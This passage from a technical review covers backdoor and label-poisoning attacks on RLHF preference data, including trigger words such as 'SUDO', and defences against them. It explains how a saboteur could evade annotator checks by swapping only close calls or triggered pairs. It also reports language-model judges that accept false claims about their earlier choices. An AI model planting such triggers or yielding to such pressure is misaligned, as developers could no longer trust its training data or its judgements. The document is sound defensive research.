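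*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar instability in ratings. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of the same dangerous request about a nuclear reactor. The paper recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that annotators don't rely on memory. In its example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

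Showing annotators the same comparison twice is a reasonable way to find people who guess, but it doesn't catch a saboteur who follows a rule. Someone who always prefers the harmful response when a trigger is present will do so both times, and may even look more consistent than honest annotators.

### Test questions with clear answers

Some preference pairs have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, and a project can use those as test questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, find them by choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

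They then tried such questions on 90 paid annotators. For each of nine prompts, annotators chose the safer of two responses. Two of the prompts were test questions, and annotators earned a bonus for getting both right. Half of the annotators saw ordinary-looking test questions. The other half saw the same two with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows how accurate each group was on the other seven prompts.

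| Type of test question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, people who failed the test questions were less accurate than those who passed, and the gap was larger with the ordinary-looking questions. This fits the team's argument that test questions should resemble the rest of the work, but the evidence is thin. With seven prompts per person, a gap of 11.1 points is less than one extra mistake each, and with 45 people in each group, the 4-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The team chose the seven prompts for their clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who pass are any better at close calls.

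Random swapping is much easier to detect with test questions that have clear answers. If honest annotators get these right 95% of the time, about 53 are enough to detect an annotator who swaps 10% of labels, compared with 2,150 ordinary pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues want test questions to have certain answers and to follow the same distribution as the other pairs, but the pairs with the most certain answers are unlike the close calls. A saboteur could therefore pass by answering every obvious pair honestly and swapping only doubtful ones. An annotator who swaps labels only when a trigger appears would also pass.

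### What developers say about their checks

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the two best-known published examples of annotator checks, both from 2022, which differed greatly. OpenAI screened its roughly 40 contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, using 75% as a soft cut-off. Anthropic's researchers spot-checked workers' writing, on the theory that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They deliberately didn't filter workers by agreement. A saboteur who writes well would pass the writing check whatever labels they chose.

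Anthropic also reports an innocent cause of swapped labels. In early versions of the harmlessness task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the less harmful response, which confused some of them and often led to errors. Anyone investigating a suspicious run of swaps should check the instructions before accusing the annotator.

*BeaverTails* (2023) describes a stricter check. An outside company labelled answers as harmful or harmless, and inspected batches had to reach 90% agreement. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months of frequent discussion between the researchers and the company. When honest annotators agree 90% of the time, the formula gives about 105 doubly labelled items as the number needed to notice someone who swaps 10% of their labels. Clearer rules can therefore make a check far more sensitive, but the labels then reflect the research team's rules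 more than the annotators' own views.

Two other projects tested annotators before they started, but a competent saboteur would pass both tests. *MENLO* (2025), which collected judgements of language quality, required a score of 80% on questions its authors had already answered, and retrained anyone who scored lower. *PLLuM* (2025), a Polish language model project, admitted annotators whose agreement with expert labels met "project thresholds".

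It is hard to work out a detection threshold from such descriptions, because that requires the number of labels per pair, the number of pairs inspected for each annotator, and the level of agreement that leads to action. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports discarding 151 of 972 judgements, but that total combines incomplete answers, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for their methods of selecting annotators and validating labels. These accounts date from 2022 to 2026 and cover a handful of projects, so they don't establish what the largest developers do now. A buyer of preference data should ask the supplier for the figures needed to work out a threshold.

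### Whether people notice that someone swapped their labels

A colleague or vendor may later swap an honest annotator's labels. Asking annotators to confirm their choices may not catch this, because *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that people rarely notice the swap.

Wu had 50 online participants each compare 20 pairs of responses from the Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, Wu used a new page to show them the response they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, Wu showed them the rejected response instead. Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 participants missed all four switches.

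The page showed only one response, without its original A or B label, which made the switch harder to spot. A project that asks annotators to review their labels should therefore show both responses. In 69 of the 200 cases, the person didn't report a switch but gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen. A project that collects written reasons when people make their choices can therefore check later for reasons that contradict the recorded label. This wouldn't catch an annotator who swaps labels on purpose and invents reasons to match.

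Wu also tested 15 language models as judges, telling each that it had preferred the response it had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, while six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given its first choice without any reasoning. Most models also gave in when simply urged to reconsider, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% across the 13 models for which that test was valid. Newer models may do better, but a project that uses a language model to recheck labels can avoid the problem by not showing it the recorded label.

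### Why reward model accuracy barely changes

If annotator checks miss the swaps, a developer could look for them in the reward model. Wu trained two small reward models on 160,800 pairs from the Anthropic dataset, swapping between 10% and 50% of the labels at random, without a trigger. The table shows how far accuracy on clean test pairs fell for the smaller model, DeBERTa.

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy |
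|---|---|
| 10% (16,080) | 0.9 points |
| 20% (32,160) | 2.5 points |
| 30% (48,240) | 4.5 points |
| 50% (80,400) | 17.4 points |

Without a clean model for comparison, a developer would not notice a fall of 0.9 points.

The reward margin, which is the average difference between the scores of the better and worse responses, fell much faster than accuracy. Halving it required swapping 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy doesn't reflect this drop because it measures only how often the better response scores higher, not by how much.

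The corrupted labels also made the reward models worse at choosing responses. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. With half of the labels swapped, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen answers no higher than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

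In Wu's experiments, swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the close calls, nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Annotator checks are also weakest on close calls. If honest people split evenly on a pair, then a is 50%, and the formula for b gives no drop in agreement however many labels someone swaps.

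Pathmanathan and colleagues found the opposite for triggers planted through DPO, where swapping the clearest pairs worked best. This is one reason not to use Wu's percentages as thresholds for a trigger. Another is that targeted swaps can do damage in much smaller numbers. In Wu's experiment, 16,080 random swaps barely changed accuracy, whereas 212 swaps on pairs with a trigger corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model. A project could therefore withstand 10% random noise and still be harmed by 0.5% targeted corruption.

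Better statistical tests did detect the random swaps. One test compares, pair by pair, a model trained on the suspect labels with a model trained on clean labels. It detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them. Another test, which used five training runs, also detected 10% corruption. Wu notes that these tests require several trained models or a reference known to be clean, which developers rarely have. Even with a clean reference, the tests would detect a trigger only if the test pairs contained it.

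### Whether strict filtering removes honest minority views

Removing every annotator with low agreement or consistency would also remove some honest people who hold less common views. If the labels are supposed to represent the public, removing those people changes the measured preferences.

Coyne argues that the right way to check annotators depends on their role. If they apply the developer's policy to new cases, the developer can reasonably check their labels against its own answers. If they judge facts, checking whether they agree with one another is also sensible. But if they report what the public thinks, or decide on its behalf, neither check is appropriate, because disagreement is part of what the project set out to collect.

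Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, using the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They report that the filtering reversed the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure probably overstates the effect. The team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and compared their majority judgement with one drawn from the full pool. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators reversed 17 of 150 judgements (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The headline figure seems to combine the two counts, which add up to 28 (18.7%). Li and colleagues had also filled the dataset with borderline prompts, whose majorities are easy to reverse, so the share would probably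 be lower in an ordinary dataset.

Even 11% is a substantial change, and filtering made the dataset stricter because the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Careless people may be more permissive, or the filter may have removed people who were sincerely more tolerant. The consistency measure can't distinguish between these explanations. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. The dataset deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so someone who distinguishes carefully between two prompts on the same theme could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

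Strict filtering has this drawback and does little to stop sabotage, because a competent saboteur scores well on both agreement and consistency. Pairs with objectively checkable answers avoid much of the problem. A project can test whether annotators notice a wrong calculation or an ignored explicit instruction, since someone with unusual views about harm or politeness should still notice both. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that true labels often don't exist for preference data, so such pairs can test only part of the work.

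A project can remove annotators who repeatedly fail checkable questions. On questions of value, low agreement should lead it to review an annotator's labels, starting with whether the unusual choices fall on one kind of prompt. Someone with a minority view about medical advice will probably disagree with others across many medical prompts. Such a view is a less convincing explanation if the person disagrees only when a particular phrase appears.

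## Finding corrupted preference pairs and limiting their effect

Annotator checks are weak on preference data, so a project has to rely more on auditing the finished pairs. The best audits of photographs compare each image with others of its class, and a truck labelled "deer" stands out because it looks like the other trucks. Preference pairs have no such classes, because "better" describes how one response compares with another for a particular prompt. The same polite refusal can be the better response when someone asks how to build a bomb and the worse one when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. Swapping the labels in a pair therefore leaves an ordinary response marked as chosen, and it doesn't look out of place among the other chosen responses.

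An auditor could instead check whether the difference between the two responses in each pair fits the usual difference between preferred and rejected responses. But this amounts to training a simple reward model, and reward models are not very good at predicting people's choices. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model matched only 73.3% of the recorded preferences. If a project used it to audit 42,537 pairs containing 212 swaps, it would flag about 155 swapped pairs and about 11,300 unswapped ones, so only one in 74 flagged pairs would be a swap.

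### What happened when researchers tried existing detectors

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the conference version of their DPO study, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried several detectors designed mainly for images. They poisoned 5% of the 42,537 harmlessness pairs (about 2,127), which was enough to install the trigger.

| Detector | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
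| Spectral signatures | Poisoned pairs that stretch the model's last-layer features in one direction | Poisoned and clean pairs didn't separate |
| Gradient clustering | Groups of pairs that push training in an unusual direction | The mostly poisoned groups contained only one to five pairs each |
| Highest training error | The 10% of pairs that the model fits worst | Missed most of the poisoned pairs |
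| Lowest training error | The pairs that the model fits best | Found 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had selected those with the highest DPO scores, but did poorly on other selections |

The poisoned pairs probably had a low error because the trigger rule has no exceptions, which makes it easier to learn than ordinary human preferences. The same thing happened with flipped image labels.

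Finding and removing 60% of the poisoned pairs would still leave about 851, twice the 425 selected pairs that planted a trigger in the same model, Mistral 7B, in another experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues. The remaining pairs might be less effective than a fresh selection, but the team didn't retrain the model without the flagged pairs to find out. They also didn't test SPECTRE, which worked far better than spectral signatures on images, so their results don't rule out every detector of this kind.

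Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, also conclude that poisoned preferences are difficult to detect, but on weaker evidence. Their attacker adds new pairs in which the preferred response praises or criticises a target such as Coca-Cola or refugees. This requires writing responses, which an ordinary annotator can't do, and the attack uses no trigger. They measured a high similarity in meaning and wording between the poisoned responses and the original preferred ones, and inferred that anomaly detection and clustering would fail, but didn't test any detector.

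In word frequency, however, the poisoned responses differed more from the preferred responses than the rejected responses did. On the Anthropic helpfulness data, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the preferred responses was 0.271 for poisoned responses and 0.151 for rejected ones. On Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, the figures were 0.319 and 0.108. The attack also put the target's name into about 1,500 preferred responses in a dataset of roughly 44,000 pairs, so counting names might have exposed it, at least for a company that people rarely mention.

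Reward model accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs was 71.8% with and without the poison, so it did not reveal this attack. But poisoning increased how often the reward models scored a poisoned response above the original preferred one, from 22.2% to 87.8%.

### Measuring a pair's effect on trusted data

An influence function estimates how a model's error on a small set of trusted pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more. An auditor can therefore look for pairs that do harm, without needing them to look unusual. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to reward models:

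influence = −(gradient of the error on the trusted pairs)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the error on the training pair)

A gradient is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises an error fastest, and H describes how the training error curves around the finished model. If the influence is positive, counting the training pair more heavily in training would make the model worse on the trusted pairs, so the training pair's label is suspect.

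H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model. Min and her co-authors approximate it and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took about a minute and a half.

To test the method, they flipped labels in two sets of 15,000 pairs from the Anthropic helpfulness data. They changed 6.56% of the labels in one set to favour the longer response, and 4.17% in the other to favour the more flattering one. The trusted pairs had the opposite tendency, with 2,629 in which the better response was concise and 171 in which it was helpful without flattery.

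| Detector | AUROC for length | AUROC for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.80 | 0.711 |
| Distance from trusted pairs, or the model's uncertainty | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 points for length and 14.8 for flattery. Fifty trusted pairs were enough for accurate detection, but they had to resemble the training data. AUROC fell to 0.620 when the pairs came from another dataset.

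The method also found real labelling errors. People rechecked the 100 unaltered pairs that looked most harmful when scored against the concise set and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Influence scores are therefore a good way to decide which labels to recheck first. They are much less useful for automatic deletion, because with an AUROC of 0.80 and 212 swaps among 42,537 pairs, an average swapped pair would have about 8,500 unaltered pairs ranked above it.

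Min and colleagues did not test triggers, which are probably harder to detect. They knew which bias they had planted and built the trusted set to oppose it. Ordinary trusted pairs wouldn't expose a trigger, because a reward model trained on the swapped pairs still judges ordinary pairs correctly. The trusted set would need some honestly labeled pairs whose prompts contain the trigger. If the trigger is in 0.5% of prompts and experts relabel 50 at random, there is only a 22% chance that at least one contains it.

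### Looking inside the reward model

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder to examine what the reward model responds to. This second network translates the reward model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used one to score preference pairs for safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activity of those models. For each feature i, they compared its total activity in chosen responses, h⁺, with its total activity in rejected ones, h⁻:

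sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating. Features more active in chosen responses count as safe, and features more active in rejected ones count as unsafe. Each pair's score is then:

pair score = (safe − unsafe activity in the chosen response) / its length − (safe − unsafe activity in the rejected response) / its length

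Suppose a 50-token refusal has a safe activity of 30 and an unsafe activity of 5, and an 80-token harmful answer has a safe activity of 4 and an unsafe activity of 44. The refusal scores (30 − 5)/50 = 0.5 and the harmful answer scores (4 − 44)/80 = −0.5. If the refusal is correctly labeled as preferred, the pair scores 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0. Swapping the responses changes the pair's score to −1.0 and moves it towards the bottom of the list.

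Shi and his co-authors report that discarding the lowest-scoring pairs improved a reward model's results on a safety benchmark. Flipping the highest-scoring pairs made the model much less safe but barely affected its chat performance, so an attacker with access to the whole dataset could use the same scores to choose which pairs to flip.

This kind of score might find the swaps in an attack like Rando and Tramèr's, where every poisoned pair rewards the more harmful response. An auditor could then check whether the lowest-scoring prompts share an odd word. But the score measures only safety, so it would probably miss a trigger that made a model recommend a product or give worse medical advice. It also requires a good deal of preparation, since the team trained the autoencoder on 100 million tokens of general text before using the preference data.

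*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether a small classifier could detect a real planted trigger from the difference between a reward model's activity on the two responses. The 7-billion-parameter reward model came from Rando and Tramèr's attack and was trained with 10% of the data poisoned.

| Test data | Accuracy using raw activity | Accuracy using autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
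| Anthropic harmlessness pairs | 54.3% | 92.7% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | 88.7% | 99.3% |

The autoencoder made the trigger's effect much easier to see. On the Anthropic pairs, suppressing the features that the trigger activated also corrected 95.1% of the triggered pairs that the model had got wrong, and kept the right preference in 95.6% of ordinary pairs. A correction trained to adjust the scores directly corrected only 21.3% of the wrong triggered pairs.

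The classifier detects triggered inputs to a finished reward model, not swapped labels in its training data. It was also trained on examples of the trigger, and anyone with such examples already knows the trigger and can search their prompts for it. The technique is more useful to someone who has inherited a poisoned reward model and can't retrain it.

### Searching for the trigger

If someone suspects a particular trigger, the most direct test is to score the same pairs with and without it. A clean reward model should still score the same response higher when a meaningless word is added to the prompt. In Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model trained with 212 poisoned pairs, adding "SUDO" cut accuracy from 74.5% to 42.5%. By the formula used for annotator agreement, about 13 test pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large.

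A team that doesn't know the trigger can test many candidates, but it needs stricter evidence for each. To test 10,000 words with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, it would need about 54 pairs per word, or just over a million scored responses, which is feasible with a small reward model. Testing every two-word phrase made from those words would take about 11 billion scored responses. These calculations ignore the fact that real words also change scores for legitimate reasons. Testing words also can't find a trigger that isn't a word or phrase, such as the length of the input.

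Searching the training labels may be easier, because a trigger in the prompts must appear often enough for the model to learn it. For each word, the auditor can collect the pairs whose prompts contain it and count how often a clean reward model disagrees with their labels. In a group of 212 honest pairs, a model with 73.3% accuracy would disagree with about 57. If all 212 labels were swapped, it would disagree with about 155, far more than chance could explain even after testing thousands of words.

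This calculation still needs an experiment to confirm it. Topics on which people often disagree with the model would stand out too. Like Wu's statistical tests, the calculation needs a reference model trained on trustworthy labels. A model trained on part of the suspect data wouldn't work, because it could have learned the trigger from that part and would then predict the swapped labels in the rest.

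### Training that allows for random mistakes

If a project can't find the swapped pairs, it can try to train in a way that tolerates them. One such method adjusts the DPO loss, the error that training tries to reduce. It assumes that each label has the same chance ε of being wrong, independently of the others:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

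A label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Averaging the corrected loss over both cases cancels the extra terms and gives exactly the loss for the true label.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested the correction on 160,000 Reddit preference pairs with 30% of the labels flipped. With random flips, it brought the model about four times closer to one trained on the correct labels, but when an attacker chose the flips to push the model towards a particular target, it made the damage almost four times worse.

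The formula helps explain why. With ε = 0.3, every label initially affects the model 2.5 times as strongly as in ordinary DPO. This helps when flips are random, because they mostly cancel out while the correct labels have more influence. But it also strengthens flips that all push the model in the same direction.

The correction does almost nothing against a trigger in 0.5% of the pairs. With ε = 0.005, a swapped pair still counts 1.005 times in the attacker's favour and only 0.005 times against. This ε matches the average error rate, but the method assumes that errors are spread evenly across the pairs, and here they occur only in the pairs with the trigger, all of which are mislabelled.

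### Dropping the pairs that could do the most harm

Yang et al. also proposed a different defence, Trim-K, which removes the K pairs whose labels would do the most damage if someone had flipped them. It doesn't try to identify which labels are wrong.

It relies on a property of the simplified DPO model described earlier, in which a fixed list of numbers represents each response and training changes only their weights. Let v be the chosen response's numbers minus the rejected response's, and let z be the model's current margin in favour of the chosen response. The pair's pull on the weights is:

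with the honest label: β(1 − σ(z)) × v

with the swapped label: −βσ(z) × v

The difference is β × v, whatever the value of z. A flip therefore does the same damage at every point in training, and the project can calculate that damage beforehand:

impact score = β × (length of v)

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses only reverses v, which leaves the score the same, so an attacker can't lower a pair's score by changing its label.

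For a dataset of N pairs with at most K flips, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average pull can differ from that of the complete, correctly labelled dataset:

difference ≤ effect of losing the dropped pairs + Kδ / (N − K)

effect of losing the dropped pairs ≤ (Kδ + S) / N

S is the sum of the K highest scores, and δ is the next highest. The term Kδ / (N − K) covers flips among the remaining pairs, none of which scores above δ.

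Suppose there are ten pairs and K is 2. The highest impact scores are 1.8 and 1.6, and the next highest is 0.5.

| Source of error | Calculation | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two flips with no defence | (1.8 + 1.6) / 10 | 0.34 |
| Two flips among the pairs that Trim-K keeps | 2 × 0.5 / 8 | 0.125 |
| Losing the two dropped pairs | (2 × 0.5 + 1.8 + 1.6) / 10 | up to 0.44 |

Trim-K cuts the possible damage from flips by almost two-thirds, to 0.125. But adding the 0.44 allowed for losing the dropped pairs brings the guarantee to 0.565, which is worse than the 0.34 with no defence. The guarantee can never be better than the undefended figure, because it always includes S/N, the most damage that K flips can do to an undefended dataset. Trim-K can therefore help only if dropping the pairs does much less damage than the formula allows, for instance because the remaining pairs contain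 the same information. If dropping them added only 0.05 in the example, the total would be 0.175, about half of the undefended figure.

The proof also gives an upper limit on the distance between the finished model and the clean one. That limit is the difference in pull divided by a measure of how sharply the training error curves. The curvature can be very small, which makes the limit too loose to be useful. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model increases the curvature, but it also reduces how much the model learns from the uncorrupted labels.

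### How Trim-K performed

In the experiments, each attack flipped 48,000 of the same 160,000 pairs. The next table gives the distance from a model trained by ordinary DPO on the correct labels, so zero is best. WDPO is an existing method designed for cases where the training data differs from the data the model is later used on.

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips aimed at a target |
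|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the targeted attack, it was worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many useful honest ones. Most of the improvement in that column came from the penalty, and trimming added a little more. WDPO's results are close to 0.1 throughout, even with no flips, so it is stable but learns less from good data.

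Trim-K's distance of zero with no flips assumes that the project correctly set K to zero. With K at 48,000 on clean data, the distance was 0.018. A version that reduces the weight of high-impact pairs instead of deleting them lowered this to 0.007. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. In tests with different numbers of flips, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were wrong, but at lower rates the defence could do more harm than the attack.

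Those lower rates matter most for triggers. Suppose a saboteur swaps 212 random pairs out of 42,537 and the project correctly sets K to 212. Trim-K would remove about one of the swapped pairs, because the impact score measures how different the two responses are, not whether the prompt contains a trigger. None of the attacks in the table used a trigger. The main experiments also trained only a simple model on top of fixed text features, and the proof doesn't cover a language model whose features change during training. A project therefore can't yet rely on Trim-K to defend against planted triggers.

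### Separating the people and the data

A project can also make the attack harder to carry out. Rando and Tramèr suggested having one group of people write the prompts and another rank the responses. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend protecting prompts from tampering, since their attack without a trigger needed to corrupt 25% of the preference pairs, too many to be practical.

Suppose 20 people each write prompts and rank responses, and the project sends each prompt to another of them at random for ranking. If a saboteur puts a trigger in their own prompts and has one accomplice, the accomplice would rank only about 5% of those prompts. The honest labels on the other 95% would teach the model to ignore the trigger. However, someone who only ranks can still use a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a topic or common phrase, by swapping the labels whenever it comes up.

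A second option is to use different prompts for reward model training and PPO, so that the trigger never appears during PPO. Rando and Tramèr didn't test how much this would help. Using different prompts offers no protection with DPO, which doesn't have these two separate stages, and little protection if the trigger also appears in the new prompts.

The evidence is better for taking the supervised examples and the preference pairs from different sources. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had no visible effect after PPO when the supervised data was clean. Baumgärtner and colleagues looked at the opposite case, with a poisoned language model and a clean reward model. Their training method generates 32 responses to each prompt and trains the language model on the one with the highest reward. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned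 model's responses, few of the chosen responses mentioned the target, unless most of the model's responses did. They didn't continue training on the chosen responses, so this is a simulation of the defence.

They also suggest that an attacker who can poison only the reward model probably needs a language model that already gives the desired response more than 5.3% of the time, but their own results show that this is not a safe limit. In one experiment where they poisoned both stages, positive mentions of refugees rose from 3.1% of replies after supervised training to 99.7% after three rounds of reward training. At 3.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 32 responses contains such a mention, so there is often one for the reward model to select. At 0.01%, the chance is about 0.3%. Clean supervised data therefore helps most when an unpoisoned model would almost never produce the planted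 behaviour.

### Capping and recording each person's work

Limiting how many pairs each person can label makes sabotage easier to notice, because a saboteur then has to swap a larger share of their labels. The table applies the earlier agreement formula to a saboteur who needs 212 swaps among the 42,537 harmlessness pairs, assuming honest annotators agree 63% of the time.

| Maximum labels per person | People needed | Share the saboteur must swap | Second labels needed to notice |
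|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | about 25 | 12.5% | about 1,380 |
| 850 | about 50 | 25% | about 350 |
| 424 | about 100 | 50% | about 90 |
| 212 | about 200 | 100% | about 22 |

Halving the cap cuts the number of second labels per person to about a quarter but doubles the number of people to check, so the total falls by about half. The benefit disappears if one person can open several accounts or recruit others. Training 200 people to a consistent standard is also harder than training 25. No experiment has confirmed these figures, but based on them, a project should probably avoid having a few people produce most of its data.

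The project should also record who wrote each prompt, who ranked the responses and what that person originally chose. It can then compare the delivered dataset with those choices to find labels that a vendor or colleague changed later. Asking annotators to check their own labels is a poor substitute, since most people in Wu's experiment didn't notice a switch.

Records of who labeled each pair also make weak detectors more useful. A clean reward model with 73.3% accuracy is far too inaccurate to identify individual swaps, but it can be used to compare annotators. Its predictions would differ from about 26.7% of an honest annotator's 1,700 labels, and from about 32.5% if that person had swapped 212. Chance typically shifts this rate by only about one percentage point, so the difference would be noticeable without a second set of labels. A high rate is a reason to review someone's labels but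 not proof of sabotage, because honest annotators also differ in their views and in the prompts they receive.

### Testing all the stages together

A team that tests its supervised data and preference pairs separately can miss an attack that works only when both are poisoned, such as Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack on PPO. A tester who paired each suspect dataset with a clean version of the other would have approved both.

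The final test should therefore combine the same data, in the same order, as the developer's planned training. As with an image audit, someone outside the team can plant a known trigger in a copy of the data, using the same words in both datasets. The team then applies its filters, trains the model through every stage and measures how often the trigger works. It should count the harmful responses the model writes as well as measuring the preferences it has learned, and repeat the training several times because results vary between runs.
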